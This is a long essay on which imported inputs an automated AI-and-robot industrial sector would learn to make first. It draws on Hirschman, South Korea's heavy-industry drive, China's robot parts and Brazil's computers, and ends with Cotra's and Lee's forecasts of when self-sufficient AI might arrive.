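Ten machines would cost little for a sector of this size. At an invented price of $50 million each and a 70% return, they would add only $350 to the cost of each robot. But Mapper designed its machine for chips of roughly the 28-nanometre kind, and finer patterns take much longer to write with electron beams. In past machines, halving the width of the lines has typically made writing about 32 times slower. At that speed, the sector would need more than 300 machines, and the cost would rise to about $11,000 per robot, almost as much as all its data-centre equipment. If AI also needed 100 times as much computing as a brain, electron beams would be far too slow.

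Electron beams would free the sector from ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf. It would still need pure silicon, photoresist, machines for etching and depositing materials, and years of work to improve its yield. Beams seem most useful at first for small batches of many different chips, such as spare controllers for imported machines. A set of masks would cost too much for a few hundred chips, and a slow beam machine could write that many chips in a few days.

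## The order in which industrialising countries replaced imports

Countries that industrialised late also had to decide which imports to replace first. Since the 1930s Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, China and many others have tried to make goods they used to import, in different orders and with very different results.

### From assembly back to parts

*The Political Economy of Import-Substituting Industrialization in Latin America* (Hirschman, 1968) reports that most countries in the region began by making finished consumer goods from imported inputs on imported machines, and only later moved on to materials, parts and machinery. But some countries made machetes or coffee-hulling machines early, because farms bought them before there was any industry. Some built spinning mills before weaving mills, because a spinning machine outperforms hand work by much more than a mechanical loom does.

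Hirschman explains the later steps with *backward linkage*, an idea he developed in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). A new industry needs inputs, and once it buys enough of them, a local producer can make them at a profit. A car assembly plant, for example, creates a market for tyres, glass and springs, and a tyre factory then creates one for rubber and steel cord. *Forward linkage* runs the other way, as when a new steelworks makes it easier to start industries that use steel.

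By the 1960s, many economists thought that import substitution would soon run out of opportunities. A country that imports 50,000 cars a year can start assembling them if the smallest efficient plant makes 30,000. But those cars contain only 50,000 tonnes of steel, and the smallest efficient steelworks makes a million tonnes a year. If plants get larger at each step back from finished goods to their inputs, while the market for each input gets smaller, substitution stops soon after assembly.

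Hirschman thought this too pessimistic. Cars, refrigerators, tins and buildings all use steel, so together they may need a million tonnes even if cars alone never will. Plants further back in the supply chain also aren't always larger. Many machine-tool makers, for example, are small firms. Hirschman concluded that a few industries act as bottlenecks, and that once a country has built one, it can add many smaller plants much more easily.

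Shared inputs should help an automated sector even more, because nearly everything it builds is a machine with motors and bearings in it.

### Why assemblers kept importing

Hirschman lists several reasons why assemblers often opposed local production of their inputs. Assemblers expected local parts to be worse, and they didn't want to depend on one local supplier when they could shop around the world. Local production would also make it easier for competitors to start up, and it might leave an assembly plant near a port in the wrong place.

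Tariffs gave them another reason. Suppose a car costs $2,000 abroad, including $1,500 of parts, and the government charges a 50% duty on cars but none on parts. A local assembler can sell the car for $3,000 and keep $1,500 after paying for the parts. If the government then puts the same duty on parts to encourage local suppliers, the parts could cost $2,250, leaving the assembler $750.

Car plants in Mexico assembled imported parts for decades and made no progress towards local engines until government rules forced the change in the 1960s. Brazil had issued similar rules in the late 1950s, and its car makers switched to local parts quickly. Market size doesn't explain this difference in timing well, since both countries had large markets by Latin American standards.

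According to Hirschman, most of the resistance disappears if the assembler makes the input itself. It then has no outside supplier to fear, and profits on parts can make up for lower profits on assembly. An automated sector under one management would make its own inputs, so the main reason import substitution stalled in Latin America wouldn't apply to it.

Hirschman's other obstacle, "technological strangeness", might still apply. Manufacturers are less likely to move into an industry whose methods they don't know. A metalworking firm can take up another kind of metalworking fairly easily, but a textile firm that needs dyes would have to learn chemistry. By this reasoning, gearboxes should be a much easier next step than photoresist for a sector that already makes robots and lathes.

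Hirschman presented many of these ideas as tentative and untested. The pessimists also had some evidence. According to Baer's *Import Substitution and Industrialization in Latin America*, many countries in the region had exhausted the possibilities for import substitution by the start of the 1970s.

### The case for starting upstream

Some economists recommend almost the opposite order, starting with *upstream* industries, which supply many other industries but buy little from them. Ernest Liu argues for this formally in *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* (2019). He asks which industries a government should subsidise when it can't directly fix markets that work badly.

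Markets can work badly when factories have to borrow to pay suppliers in advance, and lenders spend the interest on checking that they will be repaid. This makes inputs more expensive, so factories buy fewer of them. Their suppliers then buy less from their own suppliers, and the shortfall grows with each step up the chain.

Suppose weavers spend half their costs on machines, machine makers spend half of theirs on iron, and labour accounts for everything else. Each dollar spent on machines or iron costs another 10 cents in interest, and these shares of cost stay fixed.

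| Industry | Sales without the interest cost | Sales with it | Liu's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | $25.00 | $20.66 | 1.13 |
| Machines | $50.00 | $45.45 | 1.03 |
| Cloth | $100.00 | $100.00 | 0.93 |

Liu's measure, *distortion centrality*, is an industry's influence divided by its size. Influence is the percentage by which the economy's output rises when the industry becomes 1% more productive. For iron, it is 0.25. Size is the industry's sales divided by total output, which here is $93.39 because $6.61 of the $100 of cloth covers the cost of lending. Iron's size is therefore 0.221, and its distortion centrality is 1.13. The first dollar of subsidy to iron makers would raise incomes by $1.13, compared with 93 cents for a dollar given to weavers, so the government should subsidise iron, even though iron makers pay no interest in this example.

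Market imperfections are hard to measure, but Liu found that the ranking of industries hardly depended on them in 1970s South Korea or modern China. In both economies, upstream industries sell mostly to other fairly upstream industries, which largely determines the ranking. The industries that South Korea promoted scored significantly higher than the rest. For China, Liu estimates that cheap credit, tax breaks and money for state-owned firms together raised the economy's efficiency by 6.7%. The method captures only first-order effects, and Liu doesn't claim that either government's policy was the best available.

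The argument is weaker for an automated sector. In an economy without such imperfections, every industry scores 1, so there is no reason to favour upstream ones. Plants that share one owner wouldn't need to borrow to pay each other, so most of the imperfections would be in the sector's dealings with outsiders.

*Decentralized Industrial Policy*, by Chen, Liu and Song, models Chinese provinces that trade with one another. A nation may benefit from promoting upstream industries, but a single province benefits from replacing what it buys from the others. An automated sector that buys from a much larger economy is more like a province than a closed country, so it has less reason to start with iron just because iron is upstream.

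### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

Between 1973 and 1979, South Korea promoted steel, other metals, machinery, ships, electronics and petrochemicals. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) traces the decision mainly to fear of invasion. North Korea was arming, and in 1969 President Nixon had announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry. Officials thought advanced weapons were still too difficult to make, but that the country could learn to make the materials and parts for them and export enough to run plants of an efficient size.

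In 1969 the World Bank helped block an early plan for a South Korean steelworks, arguing that the country had no comparative advantage in steel.

The South Korean government relied mostly on cheap credit. Subsidised loans made up half of all domestic lending, at interest rates that averaged five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. The favoured industries also got tax breaks and were exempt, by one estimate, from an average of 80% of the duty on their imports. These policies made it easier for the new industries to keep buying foreign inputs while they learned.

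Lane uses difference-in-differences to compare the promoted industries with the rest of manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. If, for example, the promoted industries grew fourfold after 1972 and the others twofold, Lane would attribute a doubling to the policy. This assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the policy. Lane supports the assumption by showing that they grew similarly before 1973, and checks the results against the same industries in other countries.

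The promoted industries' output rose by more than 100% relative to other industries, and their output per worker by more than 15%. They also became 10 percentage points more likely to be competitive in world markets. Industries that bought from them also expanded, but the promoted industries' suppliers seem to have gained little. Some of the benefits appeared only after 1979, when President Park's assassination led the government to withdraw its support.

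This is good evidence that a country can start heavy industries years before private lenders think it should. It doesn't show that South Korea chose the best order, because Lane compares industries within the same country and can't observe how the whole economy would have done under another plan. Lane finds no sign that the drive reduced investment in other industries, though some earlier economists thought it had hurt exports. South Korea turned to heavy industry only after spending the 1960s exporting light manufactured goods such as clothes, wigs and plywood.

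Cheap loans can make a steelworks profitable for its owner even when the capital would be better used elsewhere. South Korea's success with steel is therefore weak evidence that a fast-growing automated sector should build steelworks early, though it is better evidence that the sector could learn to run one.

### Goods close to those a country already makes

In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (2007), César Hidalgo, Bailey Klinger and colleagues looked for patterns in the exports of many countries. They counted a country as a competitive exporter of a good if that good made up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. They then measured how close two goods are by how often the same countries export both:

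*closeness of A and B* = the smaller of *P*(A | B) and *P*(B | A)

*P*(A | B) is the chance that a competitive exporter of B is also a competitive exporter of A. Suppose 20 countries are competitive in motors, 10 in gearboxes and 8 in both. Then 80% of the gearbox exporters also export motors, and 40% of the motor exporters also export gearboxes. The closeness is the smaller figure, 0.4. Hidalgo and colleagues use the smaller figure because a good that only one country exports would otherwise seem very close to everything else that country exports.

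They found that countries mostly move into goods close to those they already export. A country had almost no chance of becoming competitive in a new good within five years if the closest good it already exported had a closeness of 0.1, and about a 15% chance if the closeness was 0.8. Machinery, metal products and chemicals are close to many other goods, while oil and tropical crops are close to few, so a country that exports machines has more promising goods to move into next than one that exports oil.

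This agrees with Hirschman's point about technological strangeness, and it is good news for a sector that begins with robots, motors and machine tools. But the measure doesn't show whether two goods go together because of shared skills, shared suppliers or something else, such as a good port. If the reason is shared skills, AI could weaken the pattern, because a system that has learned both metalworking and chemistry doesn't have to choose its next product from related ones. If the reason is shared suppliers, the pattern should hold for robots too.

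### China's industrial-robot parts

China's robot industry is a recent case in which the order is fairly clear, and its products are close to what an automated sector would make. An industrial robot's three main bought-in parts are its servo systems (the motors and their drive electronics), gearboxes and controller, which together account for about 70% of its cost.

Chinese companies took over the assembly of robots while they still imported many of these parts. A decade ago, imports met nearly three-quarters of China's demand for robots, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* puts local firms' share of the market at 30% in 2020. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that Chinese makers outsold foreign ones for the first time in 2024. The Chinese market that year was 295,000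 new robots, 54% of the world total. CSIS now puts the domestic share at 57% and reports that output grew by another 28% in 2025.

| | Around 2019 | Late 2022 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers and servo systems | Growing local production | Increasingly local | Local firms strong, one with 31% of the servo market |
| Strain-wave gearboxes | Mostly imported | Increasingly local | Local makers established |
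| RV gearboxes | Mostly imported | Still imported | Local makers above 60% |
| Chips inside controllers | Mostly imported | Mostly imported | About 85% imported |

The RV gearbox is a cycloidal type that carries the heavy loads at a robot's base and shoulder. I-Connect007's *Global and China Industrial Robot Industry Report, 2019-2025* describes China's attempts until then to mass-produce robot gearboxes as a failure. Japan's Nabtesco held about 60% of the Chinese gearbox market with its RV models. DIGITIMES's *China-based suppliers playing catch-up in industrial robots* found that local suppliers were gaining in everything except RV gearboxes.

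The 2024 figures for servos and RV gearboxes are less certain because they come from a seller's blog post, Cambiaplc's *China's Industrial Automation Rebounds as Localization Accelerates*, which describes a Macquarie report. If they are right, Chinese companies went from failure to a majority of the RV market in about five years. The figure for chips is no more certain, as it is an estimate from the website CMGM. The robot maker Efort claimed in the state-owned newspaper China Daily that it had localised all its own core components, down to magnetic steel sheets and brake encoders.

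Cost share doesn't explain this order, since by most estimates gearboxes cost more than either of the other parts, yet Chinese companies replaced them last of the three. Technical difficulty fits much better, with chips the most difficult, as in China's wider struggle to make advanced ones. Hirschman's account also fits in that assembly came first, but Chinese robot makers don't seem to have resisted local parts for long, perhaps because they were competing on price and the local parts were cheaper.

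Market shares also exaggerate how far China has got. The Wire China's *China Is Falling Behind at the Sharp End of the Global Robot* (2025) notes that Chinese makers are strong in low- and mid-range robots but behind Japanese and European ones in advanced models. The research firm Rhodium Group (2025) assessed Made in China 2025, the government's plan for upgrading industry, and found that the upgrading had sometimes increased demand for highly specialised imports. A factory that starts making precise gearboxes, for example, may need foreign grinding machines it never needed before.

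### Brazil's protected computers

Brazil tried to skip the assembly stage in computers. In the late 1970s it reserved its small-computer market for Brazilian-owned companies, hoping that local engineers would design their own machines. A 1984 law extended the protection for eight years. Dozens of companies entered the market, and many sold copies of IBM and Apple computers at a multiple of the American price. They still imported their microprocessors. When the protection ended in 1992, most of these companies stopped making computers or partnered with foreign firms.

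In a 1995 study, Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found that Brazilian microcomputer companies improved quickly but didn't catch up with foreign producers, who were improving too. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by 25% a year, a producer that stays four years behind charges about 3.2 times the world price, even though it improves just as fast as everyone else. Brazil's companies had little chance to close the gap because they divided a small market among themselves and exported almost nothing.

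The high prices hurt every business that needed computers. Smuggling was common, and many firms used fewer computers. An automated sector that switched to its own chips too early would face the same problem on a larger scale, because every robot and controller it built would contain slow or expensive chips.

The policy worked best in banking. The bank Itaú set up a computer company, Itautec, which supplied it with automation equipment, and Brazilian banks became unusually advanced users of computers. High inflation made fast payments very valuable to them. Itautec also had the advantage Hirschman described, since its main customer owned it and had good reason to help it improve.

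### Which causes would apply to an automated sector

Latin American countries started with consumer goods because people were already buying them. An automated sector mostly buys machines, so it would start making machinery early, whereas Latin American countries did so late. The sector would be more like nineteenth-century Britain, where manufacturers built their own steam engines and spinning machines while most factory workers still made cloth. Hirschman thinks countries that imported all their machinery learned less from industrialising than the pioneers did. A sector that builds its own machines from the start should avoid that disadvantage.

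Low wages also favoured assembly, which takes many workers and little equipment. Robots would favour it in the same way once an automated sector had enough of them, so the sector would probably start with assembly too, though human workers might be cheaper for assembling its first few robots.

Tariffs would matter much less to an automated sector, because no separate group of assemblers would lobby to keep parts duty-free and the sector could compare the full cost of each input. Fear of a supply cutoff would still matter. It drove South Korea's choices in 1973 and Korean firms' replacement of Japanese hydrogen fluoride after 2019.

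Many countries also ran short of the foreign currency they needed to pay for imports. Hirschman thought that alternating periods of shortage and plenty worked best, because shortages made manufacturers willing to try local inputs, and plenty let manufacturers import the machines needed to make those inputs. An automated sector wouldn't need a shortage to start using local inputs, but it would have to sell enough to outsiders to pay for the imported machines.

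A small home market would hold back an automated sector for much less time than it holds back a country. A sector that doubled every year would grow into a chip plant 40 times too large for it in a little over five years, while a country whose demand grew by 5% a year would take about 76 years. Brazil's computer makers couldn't expect to outgrow their small home market, but an automated sector could keep importing until its own demand was large enough.

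The supply of engineers may be the most important difference between these countries and an automated sector. A poor country with a few thousand engineers has to concentrate on a few industries, as South Korea did. AI systems could work on hundreds of inputs at once, including gearboxes, photoresist and furnace linings, and a new copy wouldn't need ten years of education. The sector could therefore learn to make its inputs in a much less sequential order than any country did.

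But the sector would still have to practise on real equipment while growing much faster than any country. South Korea's drive lasted six years, and some of its benefits took longer to appear. A sector that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in six years, so it would have to start learning to make such an input while it was still small.

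## Putting the tests together: a ranked order

Even with AI engineers for every input, a small sector has a limited number of machines to practise on, so it has to choose which inputs to make first. The table scores eight inputs for a young sector assumed to spend half its money on robots and half on other machines, buildings and power. Cost share is low if an input accounts for less than 5% of the cost of new capacity and high if it accounts for more than 15%. The other scores are judgements based on the evidence for each input, and some could easily be one grade off.

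| Input | Cost share | Supply risk | Capital intensity | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural parts | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Actuators | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Sensors | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Magnets | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Machine tools | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Steel and bulk chemicals | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Older chips | Low | Low | High | High |
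| Leading-edge chips | Low | High | High | High |

Actuators are roughly half the cost of a robot's parts, so they make up about a quarter of this sector's costs. They would score low in a mature sector.

Magnets score high on capital intensity because, in the earlier example, replacing purchases of $200 million a year took $600 million of mines and plants. The machine tools score covers ordinary lathes and mills, because the most precise grinders would score high on difficulty. Older chips have a low supply risk because dozens of firms make them, and motor controllers for a million robots would take less than 3% of one fab's output.

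### Four orders

Three orders follow directly from the table. The sector can start with the inputs that cost it most, with those it is most likely to lose, or with those that are easiest to make. A fourth order compares what the sector gains with what it has to put in. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, then

*gain per effort* = (*cost share* + *supply risk*) ÷ (*capital intensity* + *technical difficulty*)

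The numerator represents the money the sector saves and the losses it avoids by making the input. The denominator represents the plant and engineering required. Actuators score (3 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2), or 1.67, and older chips score (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.33. In the ranking, an equals sign marks a tie.

| Input | Largest saving first | Greatest risk first | Easiest first | Gain per effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
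| Actuators | 1= | 3= | 3= | 1= (1.67) |
| Machine tools | 1= | 3= | 3= | 1= (1.67) |
| Structural parts | 3= | 6= | 1= | 3 (1.50) |
| Sensors | 3= | 3= | 3= | 4 (1.33) |
| Magnets | 6= | 1= | 3= | 5 (0.80) |
| Steel and bulk chemicals | 3= | 6= | 1= | 6 (0.75) |
| Leading-edge chips | 6= | 1= | 7= | 7 (0.67) |
| Older chips | 6= | 6= | 7= | 8 (0.33) |

Four inputs stay in roughly the same place whichever measure the sector ranks them by. Actuators and machine tools are never below third, sensors are always third or fourth, and older chips are never above sixth. The other four move a lot. Steel is among the easiest inputs to make but ranks sixth for gain per effort because it ties up so much capital. Leading-edge chips rank first if the sector fears a supply cutoff, but close to last by every other measure.

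The scores of 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary, and a high score might well deserve more than three times the weight of a low one. Using 1, 3 and 9 instead swaps steel and leading-edge chips but leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

Magnets should probably rank lower than fifth. Their score includes the whole supply risk as a reason to make them, but a stockpile is a cheaper protection than a mine against suppliers refusing to sell. If the sector holds a stockpile and the remaining risk is medium, magnets fall to seventh.

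### Changing one score

The cost share of leading-edge chips is the least certain score in the table, because nobody knows how much computing a robot's AI will need. At Carlsmith's central estimate, each robot needs about $14,000 of data-centre equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts chips at roughly 49% of a data centre's capital, which makes them about $6,900 per robot. If a robot's parts cost $90,000, the middle of McKinsey's range, and the sector spends another $90,000 per robot on everything else apart from the data centre, the total is $194,000 and the chips are about 3.5% of it.

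If AI needs ten times as much computing, which is well within Carlsmith's plausible range, leading-edge chips cost about $69,000 out of $320,000, or 21%. That raises their score for saving from low to high. They then tie for first on saving and rise from seventh to fifth on gain per effort. They still rank behind actuators, machine tools, structural parts and sensors, because a fab is just as expensive and hard to run as before.

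Steel's capital intensity is also uncertain, because the sector could copy older mills that used less machinery. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* models an economy that makes each of 97 products by the cheapest available method, drawn from American production methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. When robot labour is cheap, the cheapest methods for heavy industrial goods in the model are mostly the oldest. If a mill based on a 1947 design needed little enough machinery for steel to score medium on capital intensity, steel would move up one place, to fifth.

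### Inputs that need other inputs

Steelmaking requires ore, coal and electricity. Machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics, and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. These requirements fix the order of production, but a sector that can buy steel can learn to make machines first. It has to learn to make the earlier item first only when it can't buy that item, or when making it teaches something that the later item requires.

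When the sector replaces one import, it usually has to start buying others. Suppose it stops buying $100 motors and makes them from $10 of magnets, $10 of copper wire and $5 of bearings. Its spending on imports per motor falls by three-quarters, but it now depends on three kinds of seller instead of one. A sector that follows the ranking could therefore see its import share fall for years while the number of different inputs it imports grows.

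The sector should make older chips before leading-edge ones, because making the older ones helps with the rest. Leading-edge chips rank higher for gain per effort, since sellers are more likely to refuse to supply them, but the formula treats every input separately and so leaves out what a sector learns on the way. A team that has never kept a clean room free of contamination or raised the yield of a simple motor controller is unlikely to succeed with the finest chips. The machines that make those chips also contain many ordinary ones.

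Actuators and machine tools need each other, because grinders finish the parts of an actuator and a machine tool has similar parts inside it. The sector would do best to start on both together and buy the hardest parts for each. This gives an order along these lines:

| Stage | The sector starts to make | It still buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structural parts, simple actuators, ordinary machine tools | Steel, magnets, sensors, the best bearings, precision gearboxes, controllers |
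| 2 | Sensors and precision gearboxes | Chips for the sensors, calibration equipment, the finest grinders |
| 3 | Magnets, at first from bought oxides | Rare-earth oxides, some of the magnet-making machines |
| 4 | Steel and bulk chemicals | Special grades, scrap or ore |
| 5 | Older chips | Lithography machines, photoresist, pure silicon |
| 6 | Leading-edge chips | The most specialised optics and chemicals |

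Stages 4 and 5 could easily swap places. In the earlier examples, a fast-growing sector would take about nine years to use up the world's spare steelmaking capacity, but only a little over five to grow large enough to fill an older chip plant. It might therefore have enough demand for its own chip plant while outside mills could still sell it all the steel it wanted. Even then, at a 70% return, the plant might not be worth the capital.

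The stages show when production would start. Learning would have to begin earlier, especially for chips.

### How to get into a loop

Chip-making machines contain chips, so a sector without chips must first buy either complete chip-making machines or chips to build into its own. Metzger and colleagues choose the second option for the Moon. The first lunar chips would hold fewer transistors than chips made on Earth but would be good enough for simple lunar equipment, and each generation of machines could improve on the last.

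The stock of bought chips has to last until the sector can make its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machines in one fab contain 200,000 chips, that 5% of them fail each year, and that the sector needs four years to make replacements. It should buy 200,000 chips to build the machines and 40,000 for repairs. At $20 each, they would cost $4.8 million, a tiny fraction of the price of a fab. A sector that wanted 16 fabs by the end of those four years would need at least 3.2 million chips, which is still only $64 million.

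Making enough chips to replace the stock would be easy, too. One wafer holds more than 6,000 small motor controllers, so if all the chips were about that size, some 40 good wafers would replace all 240,000. The main difficulty is the variety of chips. If the stock includes 500 kinds, the fab needs 500 designs and probably several manufacturing processes. The loop stays open as long as the sector has to buy even one kind that its machines can't run without.

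Other loops are easier to start, because a few accurate imported grinders are enough to begin making machine tools, people can assemble the first robots, and the grid can power the first solar-panel factory. The sector should also buy spares for imported machines it can't yet copy.

### Why the Moon is different

In the lunar plan, the industry starts by making crude metal parts and solar cells, and it still imports motors and sensors for its robots long after it can make the robots' structures. The order on Earth is different, mostly because of freight costs, with actuators first and steel much later.

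The next table uses invented prices. It assumes that delivery costs $50,000 a kilogram to the Moon and 10 cents a kilogram on Earth, that a $500 gearbox weighs one kilogram, and that chips cost $10 a gram.

| $100 worth of | Weight | Delivery to the Moon | Delivery on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 125 kg | $6.25 million | $12.50 |
| Gearboxes | 200 g | $10,000 | 2 cents |
| Chips | 10 g | $500 | Less than a cent |

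Heavy goods are so expensive to import to the Moon that the price of steel hardly matters there. A lunar industry should therefore start by making heavy, simple goods, even if it makes them badly. Metzger and colleagues propose that the first robots build machines like those of the 1700s, then advance to present-day technology within a few decades.

A sector on Earth has no reason to go backwards like that, because it can have a modern lathe delivered by truck and buy steel for little more than the mill charges.

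Both orders leave chips until late, on the Moon because the equipment that makes them is heavy, and on Earth because making them takes a lot of know-how and an efficient fab is large.

Freight can be expensive on Earth too, though less so than on the Moon. In a remote desert without a railway, it might double the price of steel, so a sector there would make its own sooner. A complete trade embargo would have a stronger effect, because the sector couldn't buy steel at any price. It would need to make steel, copper and chips itself, and would have to start with whichever stock would run out first.

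### Would robots learn everything at once?

Cotra and Lee disagree about how AI will take over physical work, and if Cotra is right, there may be little order in what the sector learns to make. Cotra expects physical work to be automated in much the same way as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, using different methods. Then companies trained AI on an enormous range of material, and it learned coding, conversation and essay writing "all in a mush around the same time". In physical work, factory robots do one job, and self-driving cars cope with many situations but only drive. AI that runs mines, builds power stations and repairs robots will need general-purpose robots, which could learn most of the remaining jobs together.

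Binder gives a good reason to expect this. An AI that can do every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, must already be good at spatial reasoning and real-time control, and a robot needs little else from it. Binder doesn't think the hardware is the problem either, because people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

If technical difficulty were low for all eight inputs, gain per effort would be 2.5 for actuators and machine tools, 2 for sensors, 1.5 for structural parts, 1 for magnets and leading-edge chips, 0.75 for steel and 0.5 for older chips. Most of the order would stay the same, because it also depends on cost, risk and capital. The biggest change would be that leading-edge chips rise from seventh to joint fifth.

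Even if robots have the skills to run a steelworks, they still have to build it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder assumes that AI and robots can replace every worker in every industry from the start, so no industry has to wait for skills. Yet machinery and metals grow much faster than electricity, partly because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would speed up the growth of electricity by a few months at most, because most of these buildings are in use and they contain little that a factory needs.

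Binder's model holds foreign trade constant, so the order in which its industries grow doesn't show which imports would be replaced first. That order is still good evidence that equal skill across industries wouldn't produce equal growth. Binder also expects investors to bid against each other for machinery at the start, when machine tools are scarce. A grinder sent to a gearbox plant can't also go to a pump factory, even if the robots in both places could use it well.

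Practice would also take longer in some industries than in others, even if robots learned as much from each attempt in all of them. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, making an advanced chip takes about 90 days and making iron or steel takes three, and AI might cut both to a third. At those speeds, a steelworks could complete a trial every day and a fab about one a month. Binder also assumes that AI can't entirely remove the wait for furnace linings to cure or for a new fab to reach a good yield.

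General-purpose robots may not do most of the work. *Toward deep automation* calls it cartoonish to imagine humanoids simply taking people's places in factories. Lee expects specialised machines, such as arms bolted to the floor, to do 95–99% of a job while a person does the rest. Each industry would then need its own machines, and the last human tasks would disappear one at a time, so the sequence would be longer than Cotra expects.

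Scarce capital is the main reason to expect a sequence even if Cotra is right about skills, but capital might not be scarce. A government that feared falling behind a rival could pay for plants for all eight inputs at once. The order would then depend on how long each plant took to build and start up. Those times still put chips near the end but give little basis for ordering the rest. Or a company that already owned steelworks and fabs could hand them over to AI and robots, and the sector would stop buying several inputs at the same time.

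Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI would bypass robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee thinks this could plausibly take decades. Such machines might not need gearboxes, lathes or steel, in which case the ranking would not apply to them.

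## How long full self-sufficiency would take

A sector at the last stage of this order would make leading-edge chips, but perhaps too few of them, or at ten times the market price. How long self-sufficiency takes therefore depends on how one defines it, and there are at least four possible definitions.

| Finishing line | What the sector can do with no bought-in inputs or human labour | What this means for chips |
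|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Keep its existing plant running indefinitely | Replace chips as they fail, if necessary with cruder ones |
| Growth | Enlarge the plant as well | Supply new robots and equip new chip plants |
| Market cost | Grow without paying more than outside sellers charge | Make chips as cheaply as TSMC |
| Best technology | Grow with equipment as good as anyone's | Make the most advanced chips and keep up as they improve |

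Maintaining the sector takes much less manufacturing capacity than growing it. Suppose the sector uses 6 million AI chips that last six years on average. It needs about 1 million new chips a year to replace those that fail, and another 6 million to double its stock within a year. A chip plant that could make only the replacements would supply a seventh of the chips the sector needs in a year of doubling.

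Full self-sufficiency here means the growth line, the point at which the sector can maintain and enlarge itself without outside help. The sector could reach that point with slow, expensive chips, as long as it made enough of them to keep growing.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a very similar milestone as a clearer target for forecasters than "artificial general intelligence". Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting chips, factories, power plants and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The post appeared in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits.

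The AI systems have to multiply as well as repair what they have. For a while they could multiply without new plant, by compressing themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they had used up such savings, they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations.

A sector that grows indefinitely also has to use poorer and poorer ores. Miners now dig copper ore that is about 0.5% copper. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times today's size the ore would be about 0.15% copper, and mining would take about 3.3 times as much capital. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is scattered through ordinary rock atom by atom, and extracting it might take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, so poorer copper ore wouldn't stop growth, but the sector would still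 be redesigning its machines long after it had stopped importing.

The AI systems Cotra describes could take over the existing chip industry instead of building a second one. A sector that started outside that industry would have to build its own, so with equally capable AI it would probably take longer to become self-sufficient.

Another post in Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds for automating an industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least something without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow it more than removing all the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors can't harvest anything without farmers.

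AI could reach adequacy in chip production, meaning it could run the industry without people, and still not make enough chips to replace those that fail. If AI alone could produce chips at 5% of the present rate, but replacing failed chips took 15% of that rate, the stock of working chips would shrink every year. In Cotra's view, AI supremacy across the whole AI supply chain is well past the point of bare self-sufficiency.

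### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee give very different estimates. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, and she writes in her newsletter post that it might come within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects AI research to come first. In the post on thresholds, she guesses that AI systems could barely manage research on their own within a couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later and reach supremacy within another year. The improved systems would probably learn new skills from far less data, including the skills of miners and chip engineers. She thinks the main work after that would be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate.

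She also doubts that the AI industry would take more than a couple of years to adopt AI that could do all this. Planned Obsolescence gives her reasons: the industry's culture favours new technology, it faces less regulation than consumer businesses, and AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that automated too slowly. A couple of years seems plausible for putting AI and robots into existing fabs, but much less so if the sector has to build new fabs and the machines inside them.

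Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He bases this on Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. When he wrote about them six years before the interview, he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human help and low profit margins held them back.

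Even quite fast growth would take about that long. If yearly output of humanoids doubled every year from its 2025 level of roughly 16,000, the total number of humanoids would pass 100 million after about 12 years and a billion after about 15, ignoring robots that wear out. If output instead kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, the total would reach 100 million in about six years and a billion in about eight.

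A lot depends on whether today's humanoids count as the start of the trend. Cotra leans towards thinking they are held back mainly by their AI, in which case better software could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. Human hands have many touch sensors and can control their force precisely, and a human body can work for decades.

Lee accepts that the cost of a good robot should fall predictably once production grows rapidly, but he finds reliability much harder to forecast. If a robot works for seven days before a part fails, and another robot needs two days to repair it, repairs take 29% of all robot labour. If each repair took seven days, the robots would have no time for anything else, and the sector couldn't reach even the maintenance line, however many robots it built. If each robot failed only once a year, two-day repairs would take about 0.5%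 of robot labour.

The date also depends heavily on whether the sector must run without people. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of machines. Lee thinks far more people would be needed, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

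### What would change their minds

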